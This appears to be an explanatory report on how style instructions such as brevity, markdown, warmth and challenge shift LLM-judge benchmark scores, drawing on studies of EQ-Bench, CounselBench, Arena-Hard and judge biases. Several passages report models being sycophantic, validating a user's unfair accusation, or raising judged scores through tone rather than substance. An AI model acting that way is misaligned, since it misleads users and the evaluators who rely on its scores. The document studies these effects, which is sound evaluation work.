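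The rise under GPT-5.4 came mainly from a smaller length penalty. Shorter answers reduced deductions by about 4.7 points, but the score rose by only 1.06, so the answers seem to have lost about 3.6 points on the rubric itself. The developers concluded that the cap had preserved the clinical content, partly because slightly fewer answers scored zero, but the rubric loss suggests that it removed some material the judge had credited. Both changes in score are also smaller than the uncertainty of about two points on each measurement, so the apparent disagreement between the two judges may be noise.

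The same developers also tried instructing the system to reply with a fixed two-section template when a user gave little information. In a trial on 50 examples, this appeared to raise the score by 3.4 points. But on all 525 examples, the score fell by 2.5 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and by 2.7 with GPT-5.4. With Gemini as the judge, scores rose by 22 points on surgery questions (only 17 examples) and fell by 22 on rheumatology questions (only 8). The developers' explanation was that the template suited requests for clinical documents, but the system had also used it for questions that called for advice or a diagnosis.

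## What happens when a model is told to be warmer or more challenging?

Unlike length and markdown, warmth and challenge are qualities that some benchmarks are designed to reward. EQ-Bench 3 grades both, but a search found no published results from testing either instruction on it. The most direct evidence on warmth comes from two 2026 experiments on emotional support, both scored with rubrics. Instructions to be warmer, or to listen instead of advising, raised the judges' scores for those same traits, sometimes by a lot. There is less evidence on challenge, and it is less direct.

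### EQ-Bench 3 grades both traits

EQ-Bench 3 has 45 role-play scenarios, most of them with pre-written user messages over three turns, according to LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench* page. To produce the Elo score, Claude Sonnet 3.7 compares responses in pairs and rates each on eight criteria. Two of these, demonstrated empathy and "appropriate validation and/or challenge for the scene", directly concern warmth and challenge. The other six cover practical help, insight, social skill, reasoning about emotions, how well the message suits its audience, and overall emotional intelligence.

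A warmer tone most obviously helps with demonstrated empathy. The criterion about validation and challenge can favour a warmer or a more challenging tone, depending on what the judge thinks the scene calls for. The leaderboard's separate "Warm" and "Assertive" ratings don't count toward Elo, so an instruction to be warmer can raise the Elo score only by improving the judge's view of the model on the eight criteria.

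Most of the user's messages are written in advance, so the second is the same whatever the model says in its first reply. The conversation therefore can't show a user asking "but what should I do?" after getting comfort but no help, or leaving after a reply that was too blunt, and the judge has to imagine these reactions.

EQ-Bench 4, the 2026 successor, has models talk with simulated personas for 16 turns, and three judges grade the conversations. A simulated user can react badly to a lecture or grow tired of sympathy, so either instruction might have a different effect there. But nobody has validated the new benchmark against human ratings, and here too the search found no scores for models told to be warmer or more challenging.

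There is some reason to want those figures. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures 12 kinds of bias in judges and names Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the strong models that remain highly susceptible to several of them. This doesn't show how the model reacts to a warm answer in a role-play, but we shouldn't assume its verdicts are reliable.

Training a model to handle people differently can change its EQ-Bench 3 scores substantially. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen3 models in conversations with simulated users, with a reward that depended on whether the user ended up less upset and more willing to engage. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the larger trained model scored 84.5 on the EQ-Bench 3 rubric and 1150 in Elo. The project's repository lists the untrained model at 74.3 and 948. After training, the model's results in science,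 coding and instruction following hardly changed, and its score in competition mathematics fell by 3.7 points.

The trained model placed 6th on the public leaderboard by rubric score but only 20th by Elo. That fits the project's warning that the rubric separates strong models poorly, since a modest gain can move a model past many others with nearly the same score. However, the training taught much more than tone, so these gains can't be used to estimate the effect of a one-line instruction.

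### An invented scene with three answers

Suppose a user's sister missed his birthday dinner without explanation. He has drafted a message to the whole family saying she has never cared about anyone, and he asks the model to make it sharper before he sends it tonight. This example and all the scores below are invented.

With no style instruction, the model tidies the user's message, removes one insult and suggests waiting until morning. When told to be warmer, it says that it is so sorry, that he deserved to have her there and that his anger makes complete sense, then polishes the message as he asked. When told to be more challenging, it points out that one missed dinner doesn't show that she never cared, and advises him to ask her what happened before he writes to anyone else.

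A careful judge might mark the three answers like this, from 0 to 10:

| EQ-Bench 3 criterion | No instruction | Warmer | More challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated empathy | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Pragmatic emotional intelligence | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Depth of insight | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Social dexterity | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Emotional reasoning | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Appropriate validation and/or challenge | 6 | 3 | 7 |
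| Message tailoring | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Overall emotional intelligence | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6.1 |

The warm answer gains three marks for empathy and loses three for validating a message he may regret. The challenging answer is more perceptive and more practical, but it shows him little kindness when he is hurt. With equal weights, the averages are within a quarter of a point of each other, so if a benchmark reported only the average, both instructions would appear to have had little effect.

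If a less careful judge mistakes the warm answer's kind tone for appropriate validation and gives it a 7 on that criterion instead of a 3, the answer's average rises to 6.4 and it beats both of the others. Those four extra marks are score inflation, but the three extra marks for empathy are arguably deserved.

The scene affects the score as much as the judge does. If the user had written that his sister had died, the warm answer would probably do best on nearly every criterion, and the challenging model would have nothing useful to challenge. So the effect of either instruction on the overall benchmark score depends on how many scenes call for comfort and how many call for an objection.

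### Warmer prompts raise empathy marks by up to a point

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran what is probably the closest published experiment to a style probe for warmth. They tested two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, under each of eight system prompts on 11 sets of questions, including CounselBench, which covers mental health. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for empathy and was told not to confuse empathy with correctness, safety or detail.

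Four of the prompts form a scale of warmth. The baseline asks for direct, concise and accurate answers and forbids "emotional language, pleasantries, or supportive commentary". The light prompt asks for a polite, approachable tone. The moderate prompt asks the model to be warm and caring and to acknowledge the user's feelings in every response. The extreme prompt makes emotional connection and warmth the highest priority in every interaction.

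A longer prompt, Global Warmth, tells the model to write as if it were the user's closest and most supportive friend. It comes from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. The last three prompts, which Shi and colleagues wrote, tell the model to be warm only where it fits or to put accuracy ahead of warmth.

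The table shows each model's empathy scores and the share of medical reasoning questions it answered correctly, both as judged by GPT-4o.

| System prompt | Empathy, GPT-4o-mini | Empathy, Llama | Medical answers correct, GPT-4o-mini (%) | Medical answers correct, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.67 | 3.47 | 60.9 | 43.4 |
| Light | 3.91 | 3.75 | 61.1 | 43.9 |
| Moderate | 4.18 | 4.04 | 63.6 | 39.6 |
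| Extreme | 4.73 | 4.69 | 62.1 | 33.7 |
| Global Warmth | 4.34 | 4.67 | 63.3 | 21.7 |
| Selective Empathy | 3.35 | 3.64 | 61.9 | 46.0 |
| Accuracy First | 3.79 | 3.78 | 61.4 | 46.7 |
| Guardrailed Warmth | 3.79 | 3.77 | 61.7 | 45.0 |

Both models' empathy scores rose each time the prompt asked for more warmth. From the baseline to the extreme prompt, GPT-4o-mini gained 1.1 points and Llama gained 1.2, on a scale only four points wide.

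The baseline prompt exaggerates this effect because it tells the model to be cold. The experiment has no placebo prompt and no run without a system prompt, so the light prompt is the fairest starting point available. Compared with the light prompt, the moderate prompt added a little under 0.3 points for each model, and the extreme one added 0.8 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.9 for Llama. A company that wanted a friendly assistant might write something like the moderate prompt, but few would use the extreme one, which tells the model to put emotional connection above everything else.

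The marks come without confidence intervals, but their uncertainty can be roughly estimated. CounselBench has 367 rows in this experiment but only 100 distinct questions. If we use 100 as the sample size and treat the two sets of marks as unrelated, the uncertainty in GPT-4o-mini's full gain is about 0.4 points either way, even if the marks for each prompt were spread as widely as the scale allows. The gain of more than a point is therefore real, but a gap of 0.1 between two prompts could easily be chance.

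GPT-4o's marking scheme reserves a 5 for answers that are "highly compassionate, validating, nuanced, and emotionally precise", and the extreme prompt tells the model to be "deeply compassionate" and "validating". Because the prompt and the marking scheme describe nearly the same qualities, the higher marks mostly show that the models followed the prompt. For a style probe, this is a successful manipulation check, since it confirms that the prompt changed the style. The higher marks would count as score inflation if someone presented them as a measure of how good the counselling was.

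The judge's marks are reasonably trustworthy as a manipulation check when differences are large. Shi and colleagues chose the judge's prompt from five candidates because its marks agreed best with human ratings of existing CounselBench answers. In a separate test, people rated the empathy of different answers to the same question. GPT-4o put pairs of answers in the same order as the human ratings about 78% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 80% of the time. The friend-or-stranger warmth measure that Ibrahim and colleagues used agreed with people only 31% of the time. It was built to measure warmth, not empathy, but the gap suggests that the two should not be treated as the same thing.

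One prompt had the opposite of its intended effect on GPT-4o-mini. Selective Empathy is an instruction to acknowledge feelings briefly on sensitive topics and not to add "unnecessary warmth" to factual answers. GPT-4o-mini scored 3.35 with it, lower than with the baseline that banned emotional language. Shi and colleagues think the model applied the warning about unnecessary warmth too broadly, even to questions about mental health. Llama's score rose slightly with the same prompt. A researcher who tested only this wording on GPT-4o-mini might have concluded that asking for empathy lowers empathy scores.

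The same researchers also ran a training experiment that included a neutral condition, which their prompting experiment lacked. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations, once with the original replies and once with the replies rewritten to be warm. The warm versions scored 0.96 to 1.30 points higher on CounselBench. This agrees well with the prompting result, although training changes a model more deeply than an instruction does.

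Training on warm replies doesn't always raise scores, though. When Shi and colleagues trained the models on a smaller set of 4,803 examples matched to the tests, with every reply written in the same warm manner, two models' scores rose by only about 0.1 over the untrained versions, and the third's fell by 0.39. They attribute the inconsistency mainly to CounselBench's narrow range of questions and its reliance on an LLM judge.

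### When the judge is grading something else

The medical questions are a better test for inflation because they don't measure warmth. GPT-4o judged whether the model's final answer matched a reference answer in medical meaning. The warm prompts didn't clearly raise scores. GPT-4o-mini stayed between 61% and 64% with every prompt, a difference barely distinguishable from chance variation with 700 questions. Llama's score fell from 43% with the baseline to 34% with the extreme prompt and 22% with Global Warmth.

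A judge with a reference answer has little room to reward tone, so this result doesn't carry over to benchmarks without one. GPT-4o also marked each medical answer from 1 to 5 for clinical correctness, coherence, relevance, support for the answer and overall quality, and these marks may be more revealing. Shi and colleagues recorded them but did not report them. If Llama's mark for overall quality held steady with Global Warmth while its share of correct answers halved, that would be direct evidence of inflation, even though the judge could see the right answer.

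GPT-4o also judged safety, by labelling responses to 700 risky prompts as safe or unsafe. GPT-4o-mini's safe share rose from 77.1% with the baseline to 88.3% with the extreme prompt. Warmth may not explain all of this increase, because the light prompt, which asks for little more than politeness, already raised the share to 83.0%, and all of the other prompts beat the baseline too. The baseline's demand for direct, concise answers may have contributed to the gap by making the model less careful. Llama showed no steady trend, with safe shares between 78% and 85% across the eight prompts.

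It's also unclear whether GPT-4o-mini's warm answers were safer or only sounded safer. Shi and colleagues suggest that a warm prompt makes the user's welfare more prominent, which could lead a model to withhold dangerous details. A judge might also be more lenient toward a caring tone. Distinguishing these explanations would require human ratings of the same responses, or answers rewritten to change only the tone.

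On general-purpose benchmarks, the closest evidence is still the Arena-Hard test in which models were asked to be "chatty". One model's score stayed about the same and two others fell. Friendliness may not raise the score a judge gives to travel plans or code, so the large gains on CounselBench don't imply that warm prompts will raise scores everywhere.

### Listening instead of advising

An instruction can also ask for warmth that is mostly restraint. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a rubric for emotional support with nine criteria, each scored from 1 to 10. One criterion, advice restraint, covers whether a model avoids rushing into advice when the user wants to be heard. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower on it than the older GPT-4.1.

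To find out whether GPT-5 had lost the ability, the researchers ran it on 30 scenarios, each a three-turn conversation with another model playing the user. They used two system prompts. One was their default prompt for emotional support, and the other added an instruction to reflect and validate, and to give advice only if the user asked. Because the prompts differ only in that instruction, this comparison is cleaner than the one between Shi and colleagues' baseline and extreme prompts.

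Adding one instruction raised GPT-5's score for advice restraint by 3.46 points (95% interval 2.71 to 4.19), to 9.32, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. GPT-4.1 gained only 0.75 points, and its interval included zero. It already held back advice by default, so the instruction had little to change.

The size of the gain depended heavily on the judge. When GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 graded the same conversations, the gains were 1.67 and 1.50 points, less than half the gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. Both intervals excluded zero, so the improvement wasn't limited to Claude's scores. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the unusually low scores Claude gave GPT-5's default conversations.

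The researchers conclude that GPT-5 still had the ability to listen and that its training had suppressed it. That seems fair, since a single instruction could hardly teach a model to listen. But the instruction also came close to restating the criterion, which penalises unrequested advice. A model that stops giving such advice deserves a higher score on that criterion, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better counsellor, because some people who describe a problem do want a plan.

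A gain of 3.46 points on one of nine criteria would raise the average by only 0.38 if the other eight stayed the same. An average can therefore easily hide a large change in one criterion. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, advice restraint fell by 2.44 points, but the average over all nine criteria fell by only 0.32, partly because GPT-5 did better at recalling what the user had said earlier and at making its validation specific.

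On EQ-Bench 3, the same instruction might raise scores for demonstrated empathy and lower them for pragmatic emotional intelligence, as in the invented scene. We can't tell from Huang and colleagues' result how the overall score would change.

### Telling a model to disagree

In the same experiments, two of the prompts by Shi and colleagues come closest to testing challenge. Accuracy First tells the model to correct wrong beliefs "clearly, not agreeably". Guardrailed Warmth tells it never to agree with incorrect claims in order to be supportive. Both also allow warmth where it is appropriate, so neither asks for challenge alone. They are also about factual errors, whereas a user who asks for a more challenging assistant may want it to question a plan, a motive or a one-sided story.

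For empathy, both prompts scored about 3.8 with both models, close to the light prompt and well below the moderate one. Telling the models to correct the user therefore did not lower their empathy scores much, at least compared with telling them only to be polite. But it couldn't have raised them much either, because the judge was told to score only empathy. A model would get no credit for helpfully questioning a user's belief that a friend's silence must mean hatred.

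It is also somewhat unclear how much more willing the models became to disagree. In another test, a user states an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, and the model chooses between fixed answers. Choosing the answer that matches the user's view counts as sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. With Accuracy First, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the user in 11.0% of cases, up from 6.9% at baseline, and Llama did so in 22.8%, up from 3.7%.

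The instruction hardly changed GPT-4o-mini on this measure, and even Llama still sided with the user more than three-quarters of the time. This may be partly because many of these questions are matters of opinion, so an instruction to correct false claims might not apply. Whatever the reason, GPT-4o-mini's steady empathy score is weak evidence of how the judge would rate an answer that did push back.

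The same prompts had a much bigger effect on MASK, a test that pressures models to say things they don't believe. One request is for a persuasive article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. GPT-4o reads the response and decides which belief it expresses, and the score is the share of cases in which the model stays honest. Accuracy First raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 12.0% to 66.4% and Llama's from 50.4% to 84.8%. Such a rise is mostly deserved, since the test is meant to measure whether models resist these requests.

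Warmth had a less predictable effect there. The extreme warmth prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's honesty score to 51.2% but lowered Llama's slightly from its baseline, to 48.0%. GPT-4o-mini's results contradict the assumption that warm models must give in and challenging ones must resist.

Some scenes need both traits at once. Zhu and colleagues included a set of scenes called Defense, in which a simulated user pressures the model to cross a boundary and the model should "remain firm but warm". The score measures changes in the simulated user's mood and trust, with zero meaning no change from the start. With Qwen3-Max playing the user, all 15 models scored below zero on Defense, from −2.4 to −21.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall average and scored +56.5 in scenes that called for comfort, but −14.6 on Defense.

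Some models failed by keeping the boundary rigidly and offering little comfort or practical explanation. Others wrote long, polite replies that read like templates and never addressed what the user was upset about. An instruction to be warmer might help the rigid models and make the evasive ones worse, and an instruction to be more challenging might do the reverse. Zhu and colleagues tested neither instruction, so this is only a guess. But it's a good reason to report a style probe's results scene by scene, since large effects in opposite directions could cancel out in an average.

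Asking the judge about specific behaviours instead of general warmth would also help. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, divide emotional support into three kinds: soothing (offering comfort), reframing (suggesting another way to see the situation) and endorsing (accepting the user's account of who or what is to blame). In the scene with the missed birthday dinner, "your anger makes complete sense" is soothing. Pointing out that one absence doesn't prove the sister never cared is reframing. Polishing the message without questioning its accusation comes close to endorsing it.

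An instruction to be warmer could increase soothing, endorsing or both, and a single empathy score doesn't distinguish them. Ordinary readers may also miss endorsement. In Chi and colleagues' study, lay raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that experts had confirmed. Two LLM judges agreed substantially with clinically trained raters, which suggests that a judge can separate these behaviours when its instructions name them. A test of warmer prompts on EQ-Bench 3 could label the two separately to check whether a higher score came from more comfort or from more agreement with what the user already believed.

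## Why does style change a judge's verdict?

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one can apply to the same verdict. The rubric may include the trait, in which case the judge is following instructions. A good impression on one criterion may raise the marks on others. A longer answer may contain more information. Training may have biased the judge toward certain styles, or the judge may rely on tone when it doesn't check the content. Most of the evidence comes from rewritten answers or comparisons between models, not from style instructions.

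### The rubric names the trait

GPT-5's higher marks for advice restraint, described above, are easy to explain because the instruction nearly repeated the criterion. General rubrics can also reward style through criteria such as clarity.

Ji and colleagues had judges mark each scientific idea for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. In the style-only versions, the text was wordier, grander or more confident, or it stressed novelty or practical uses. Their Style Bias Index takes the style version's gain over a plain version and subtracts the paraphrase's gain over the same plain version. The plain version cancels out:

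(style − plain) − (paraphrase − plain) = style − paraphrase

The index is the average absolute difference between a judge's marks for a styled version and for a paraphrase. A judge that always marked both the same would score 0.

Scores from four general-purpose judges shifted by an average of 0.566. Clarity scores shifted most, by 1.185, followed by feasibility scores, by 0.702. Ji and colleagues don't give separate figures for the other three criteria, but if all five count equally, the shifts for those three must average about 0.31.

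The shift in clarity scores may be partly justified, because a wordy version can be harder to follow. The shift in feasibility scores is harder to justify, since confident wording doesn't make an experiment easier to run. Small changes in content could explain some of it. Annotators who checked 240 rewritten pairs found the scientific substance preserved in 92.5% and the quality unchanged in 89.7%.

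The index doesn't measure direction, so it doesn't show whether grand or confident wording raised the marks. It will also be above zero if a judge's marks vary from run to run, even when style has no effect. Still, the shifts were large enough that restyling changed 4.6% of a judge's top 5 ideas and 15.9% of its top 30, compared with the plain versions.

### Judges choose their own weights

A rubric can list several criteria without fixing how much each one counts. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried to find out what weights judges use. They changed Arena-Hard's grading prompt so that the judge compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and also gave an overall verdict. Then they checked how closely models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores. Averaged over four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude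 3.5 Sonnet, the correlations were:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly. But these correlations don't show how much weight the judge gave each criterion. Stronger models may be both more correct and better written, in which case both criteria will correlate with the overall score even if the judge bases it on only one of them. Most of the models also had nearly identical safety scores, which left little variation to correlate with the overall score.

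A second experiment tested cause and effect more directly. The researchers made several versions of one model's answers, changing every answer in a version in the same way, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. For one version, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand. For the others, they told a language model to rewrite the answers without changing the facts.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
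|---|---|
| Repetitive, with a plain vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic | 96% |

A model that originally scored 40 would drop to about 35 with the factual errors and to less than 2 with the sarcasm. For most users, a wrong answer is surely worse than a rude one, so these penalties look badly out of proportion.

The changes weren't equally strong, however. The errors affected one fact per answer, while the sarcasm ran through the whole text, under an instruction to make it "obnoxious and irritating". The rubric also listed style, so some deduction was justified. A heavy penalty for an obnoxious tone doesn't imply a reward for a warm one, because the default answers may already be polite enough to earn full credit. Feuer and colleagues studied only Arena-Hard and warn against assuming that other LLM-judged benchmarks behave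 the same way.

### A good impression spreads

The near-perfect correlation between style and overall score could also arise because the judge forms one general impression and then marks every criterion to match. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces research on it in human raters back to Thorndike in 1920. In the invented scene about the missed birthday dinner, the careless judge made this kind of mistake when it gave a kind answer a high mark for appropriate validation.

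*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study of Arena-Hard, found signs of a halo effect. Most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, so the judges barely distinguished between them. But the marks for the five criteria explained the judges' individual verdicts poorly, leaving 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it judged without reasoning first. Once the researchers converted the verdicts into Elo-style scores, the criteria appeared to explain all of the variation. The 0.999 for style in the earlier study may therefore be so high partly because of aggregation.

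A judge's scores on different criteria can correlate highly without a halo effect, because good answers are often good in several ways. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to remove this overlap. He had 12 LLM judges mark student essays on several criteria, then used a statistical model to account for each essay's quality and each judge's severity, and measured the correlation that remained between the criteria. For the median judge, it was 0.19 on one set of English essays and 0.37 on another. The trained human raters had higher correlations, 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second.

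The judges didn't show a stronger halo effect than people, but Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved because an earlier, preregistered version using different essays had suggested the opposite.

When six cheaper judges in the same study marked each criterion in a separate request, the median remaining correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, which suggests that marking all the criteria together caused about half of it. On Arena-Hard, marking criteria separately changed the raw scores considerably but not the ranking of models, so removing some of the halo may not change which model wins.

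None of these experiments varied warmth. They make it plausible that a friendly tone could raise a mark for accuracy or insight, but they don't measure how often it does.

### Longer answers can contain more information

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) attributes win rate to two factors, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers whether an answer is trustworthy, meaning correct, consistent and free of toxic content, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it tends to grow with length. In this account, length affects the verdict by changing the information mass.

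Suppose an answer says to boil an egg for ten minutes and then put it in cold water. Adding that the cold water stops the cooking raises the answer's information mass. Repeating that the egg needs ten minutes makes the answer longer but adds almost no information. Changing ten minutes to two lowers the answer's desirability without changing its length.

On this view, a judge's preference for a longer answer is reasonable, rather than a bias, when the extra text tells the user something useful. This could partly explain the higher scores for detailed answers on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Soumik's judges also nearly always preferred a complete answer to one cut short.

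Information can't explain everything, though. Three of Soumik's five judges also preferred answers that had been expanded without new content, which is a bias. More information isn't always better for the user either. Someone cooking an egg doesn't need a history of the egg timer, even if it adds new and accurate information. The decomposition describes what changes a win rate, but whether the change is deserved depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

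This explanation accounts for the effect of detail better than the effect of warmth. "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting" gives the user little information about the problem they asked about. If such a sentence raises a score on a general benchmark, the cause is probably not the information it contains.

### Judges learn tastes from their training

Language models learn from human writing, from people's preferences between answers and often from other models' output. A judge could learn to favor certain styles from any of these.

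Judges tend to favour their own answers, which is one sign that style affects their verdicts. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites later work linking this preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, not only to which model wrote it. Ye and colleagues compared the marks that models gave their own answers with the marks other models gave those answers. GPT-4 Turbo gave its own answers 6.98 out of 10, while the other models gave them 6.38. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 7.04 and 6.68. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave its own answers a lower mark than the others did, 5.21 against 6.25. These gaps mix self-preference with general leniency, because a lenient judge would give high marks to all answers, including its own.

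Judges may also have learned what human voters like. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues compared rankings of eight leading models and found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and the human votes on Chatbot Arena. Arena-Hard's correlation was only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests that mostly have right answers. These figures are rough because they cover only eight models, but they fit the idea that judges have learned human tastes as well as human standards of quality.

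Human preferences may themselves reward style. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that methods that did not assess the quality being judged could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Guessing between two answers would match half the labels, so surface clues help predict the labels but fall far short of determining them.

Training a model on preference data can raise its judged score without a similar gain in knowledge. In one experiment by Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, a second round of training on preference data raised a small Llama model's Arena-Hard score from 18.0 to 40.8, while its score on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Its instruction-following score rose slightly and its safety score rose by 5 points, so some of the Arena-Hard gain may reflect real improvement.

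Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, found that two judges could have opposite preferences. They trained copies of a small Llama model either on clean answers or on answers altered with features such as extra length, emotional language or citations. GPT-4o gave the copies trained on 10 to 50 clean answers about 8.8 out of 10 and those trained on altered answers 8.3 to 8.5. JudgeLM, an open model trained for judging, scored the copies trained on altered answers slightly higher, by at most 0.3 points. The difference is small and the study gives no confidence intervals, so this is only weak evidence that JudgeLM's training was responsible.

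### Emotional tone can lower a score

If judges simply favored emotional or friendly writing, adding emotion to an answer should help it. Ye and colleagues tested this on 500 questions in mathematics and school science, each with a better and a worse answer. They rewrote one of the two answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and recorded how often the judge's verdict stayed the same.

The table gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same. The column for all tones averages the eight combinations of four emotions and two answers.

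| Judge | No alteration | All tones | Better answer cheerful | Worse answer cheerful | Better answer angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.8 | 80.4 | 80.3 | 91.0 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.0 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 88.8 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 97.0 | 24.3 |
| GLM-4 | 97.0 | 67.9 | 77.0 | 90.5 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.9 | 66.0 | 60.9 | 97.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 99.4 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 87.1 | 28.3 |

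Judging the same pair twice almost never changed the verdict, so randomness can't explain these results. A fearful tone distorted verdicts the most, with sad and angry tones close behind. When the better answer was made to sound angry, GPT-4o changed its verdict in about three-quarters of the pairs.

Cheerfulness did less harm, but it didn't seem to help. Making the better answer cheerful changed 20% to 39% of the verdicts. Making the worse answer cheerful changed 2% to 13%, so cheerfulness could not often have made it win. Ye and colleagues conclude that judges generally resist emotional language.

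This is the best evidence against the idea that any warm tone raises scores. It is also consistent with the Arena-Hard test, where asking for chattiness didn't help. But cheerfulness isn't the same as warmth, and excitement about a multiplication problem is odder than kindness to a grieving user. These results don't contradict the higher empathy scores on CounselBench, where the judge was rating empathy and the users had described personal problems.

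### Tone may replace checking

When a judge can't easily tell which answer is better, a confident or pleasant tone may decide the verdict. One of Ye and colleagues' examples seems to fit this pattern. Both answers correctly said that "laughter" would not appear on a dictionary page that runs from "lever" to "litter". But the first explained that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet, when it actually comes before "lever".

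Claude 3.5 Sonnet called this explanation accurate and preferred the first answer. After the researchers gave that answer an angry tone, the judge still called it accurate but described its tone as confrontational and switched to the second answer. The judge could have caught the mistake by comparing a few letters, but it apparently didn't, and tone decided the verdict. A single example can't show how common this is.

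If tone fills in for missing evidence, it should matter most when two answers are close in quality. Ye and colleagues report that biases were stronger on a dataset where the answers differed less. But they tested different biases on each dataset, such as fake citations and answer order on that one, and length and emotion on the one with larger quality gaps, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of similar quality. Emotional tone was one of the strongest influences they measured, even though they tested it where the quality gaps were larger.

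Ji and colleagues ran a more useful test by giving judges something to check against. In one condition the judge saw only the idea. In another it also saw the titles and abstracts of 50 related papers. They measured how well judges recognised substance in two ways:

- The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the version with stronger content gets the higher mark, for example a plain version over one with a logical flaw.
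- The Adversarial Win Rate is the share in which a plainly written strong idea gets a higher mark than a weak one with persuasive packaging.

Ties count as failures on both measures, so a judge that gives everything the same mark scores zero.

If judges relied on style because they lacked evidence, giving them the papers should have made them less sensitive to style and better at recognising substance. Averaged over the four general-purpose judges, the Style Bias Index fell from 0.73 to 0.32, but the Substance Recognition Rate also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44, as did the Adversarial Win Rate, from 0.58 to 0.53. The judges seem to have become less responsive to differences in general. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement in the style index came from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which could barely recognise substance with or without the papers.

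The test doesn't rule out the explanation, because abstracts of related papers help a judge assess novelty but provide little evidence about whether a proposed method would work. A stronger test would give the judge a worked solution or a list of known errors and then measure how much tone still affected the verdict.

### Are newer judges less affected?

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o using rubric scoring on 50 questions. They altered good answers in 11 ways, including extra length and emotional tone. Almost all the changes lowered the average score, though changes of style usually lowered it only slightly. Expanding an answer lowered GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 8.78.

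All three judges gave much lower scores to answers with factual errors. GPT-5.1's average fell from 9.20 to 3.38, Claude's from 8.96 to 3.22 and GPT-4o's from 9.12 to 4.00. This looks like the reverse of the Arena-Hard experiment, in which errors lowered scores by 13% and sarcasm lowered them by 96%. Newer models can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and scored much like the other two. The tasks, the kinds of error and the grading method also differed. Gao and colleagues attribute the low scores for errors to their rubric, which stressed correctness and relevance.

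Their design also made score inflation hard to detect. They chose the 50 original answers because GPT-4o had given them the highest marks, typically 9 or 10 out of 10, so a style change could lower a mark substantially but barely raise it. A test of whether warmth inflates these judges' scores would need to start with average answers.

Other recent results are less encouraging. In Soumik's test, the judges that strongly favored markdown included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, while the older GPT-4o was nearly neutral. *Style over Substance* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues) compared two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, with human judges of conversations among several people. Agreement was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.11 to 0.17. This doesn't prove that style misled the models, but social conversation is where an instruction to be warmer or more challenging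 would matter most.

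## When is a higher score a real improvement?

If an instruction makes a support chatbot kinder and its users want kindness, a benchmark of emotional support should give it a higher score. The company that runs the chatbot would have a good case against calling the increase "inflation", and the same argument applies to benchmarks that test qualities other than empathy.

### Why some gains are deserved

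On a test of empathy, such as EQ-Bench 3, a kinder reply deserves its higher score as long as the kindness helps the user and isn't, for example, agreement with an unfair accusation.

An instruction can also bring out an ability that the model already had, as with GPT-5's restraint in giving advice. Shi and colleagues found a more surprising case in mathematics, where a program rather than an LLM judge checked the final answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 39.0% of the 1,319 school problems in GSM8K with the baseline prompt, and 64.6% with Global Warmth, the prompt that tells it to write like the user's closest friend.

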